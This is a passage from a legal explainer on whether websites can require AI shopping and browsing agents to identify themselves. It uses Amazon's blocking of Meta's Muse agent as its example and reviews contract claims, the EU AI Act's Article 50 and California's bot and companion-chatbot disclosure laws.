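| Whom the site can sue | Whoever gained access | Whoever accepted the terms | Whoever knowingly caused a customer to break the terms |
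| Whether hiding matters | Only as evidence about permission | Yes, if the terms require disclosure | Yes, if the provider knew of the requirement |
| What the site has to show | The five points in the CFAA | An agreement, a breach and usually a loss | A contract, knowledge of it, intent, a breach and a loss |
| Possible result | Damages, an injunction or prosecution | Damages or a closed account | Damages or an injunction |

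Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse shows how awkward the contract can be. Muse, an agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, works in a browser on a virtual machine and asks the user to confirm purchases, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. Amazon began blocking it on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted.

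Amazon's complaints, however, were about Meta. It objected that Meta had given no notice and that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials, although Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that the conditions are an agreement with the shopper, and Meta is not a party to it. Amazon's robots.txt file lists by name 99 agents that should stay off the whole site, but it couldn't list Muse because Meta has published no name for it.

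A site in this position can close the customer's account, but that punishes someone it wants to sell to. It can sue the customer, but it may have no measurable loss if the agent ordered and paid for a kettle. To hold the provider to the contract, the site would have to show that the provider itself agreed to the terms, perhaps through employees who opened accounts. A claim that the provider induced customers to breach the terms may fit better, and a letter like the one Amazon sent Perplexity would help prove that the provider knew about those terms.

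Terms are weaker still against visitors without an account. American courts usually ask whether visitors had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them. A link at the foot of a page may not be enough to bind the user of an agent that reads one fare and leaves. If the agent ticks a box to accept the terms, its user probably can't avoid them by arguing that the software did it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts that software makes on a person's behalf.

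Despite these difficulties, a site can still block agents. The August decision lifted an order against Perplexity, but it did not require Amazon to serve Comet. In practice, a site can enforce a demand for identification only against agents it can recognise even when they don't identify themselves.

### Laws on disclosing AI

A statute could require agents to identify themselves regardless of a site's terms. The best-known disclosure laws in Europe and California were written mainly to protect people who might mistake software for a person, and Amazon did not rely on any of them in its original suit.

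Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. As adopted, the act applies this duty from 2 August 2026.

Article 50 doesn't seem to require a browser agent to identify itself when it loads a railway's timetable or submits a booking, because the agent's user already knows that it is an AI and the railway's server is not a natural person. The answer may change if the agent writes to the railway's customer service and an employee replies, since the employee is a natural person who may not realise that software wrote the message. Even then, it is unclear whether the duty would apply, because the provider could argue that it built the agent to operate websites, not to converse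 with strangers.

Another part of Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. This could affect a product review that an agent writes, but marking the review would not identify the visitor to the site.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to interact online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the purpose is also to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

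The law's definition of a "person" includes companies, so a shop could argue that the law protects websites. The argument would probably fail against an ordinary shopping agent. The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person, and a customer's Amazon account has usually been used by a person. An agent that sends Chrome's user-agent string may mislead the shop about what it is, but the order is real and the customer intends to pay. A bot that posted fake praise to sell a product would be a much clearer violation.

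A newer California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed for social conversation. Their operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. The law protects the system's user, but a browser agent's user already knows that the agent is not human, while the website it visits may not.

A provider could therefore satisfy all three laws in ordinary use even if its agent sends Chrome's user-agent string to every site. The header that Amazon demands might not satisfy Article 50 when an agent writes to customer service, because only a server receives it.
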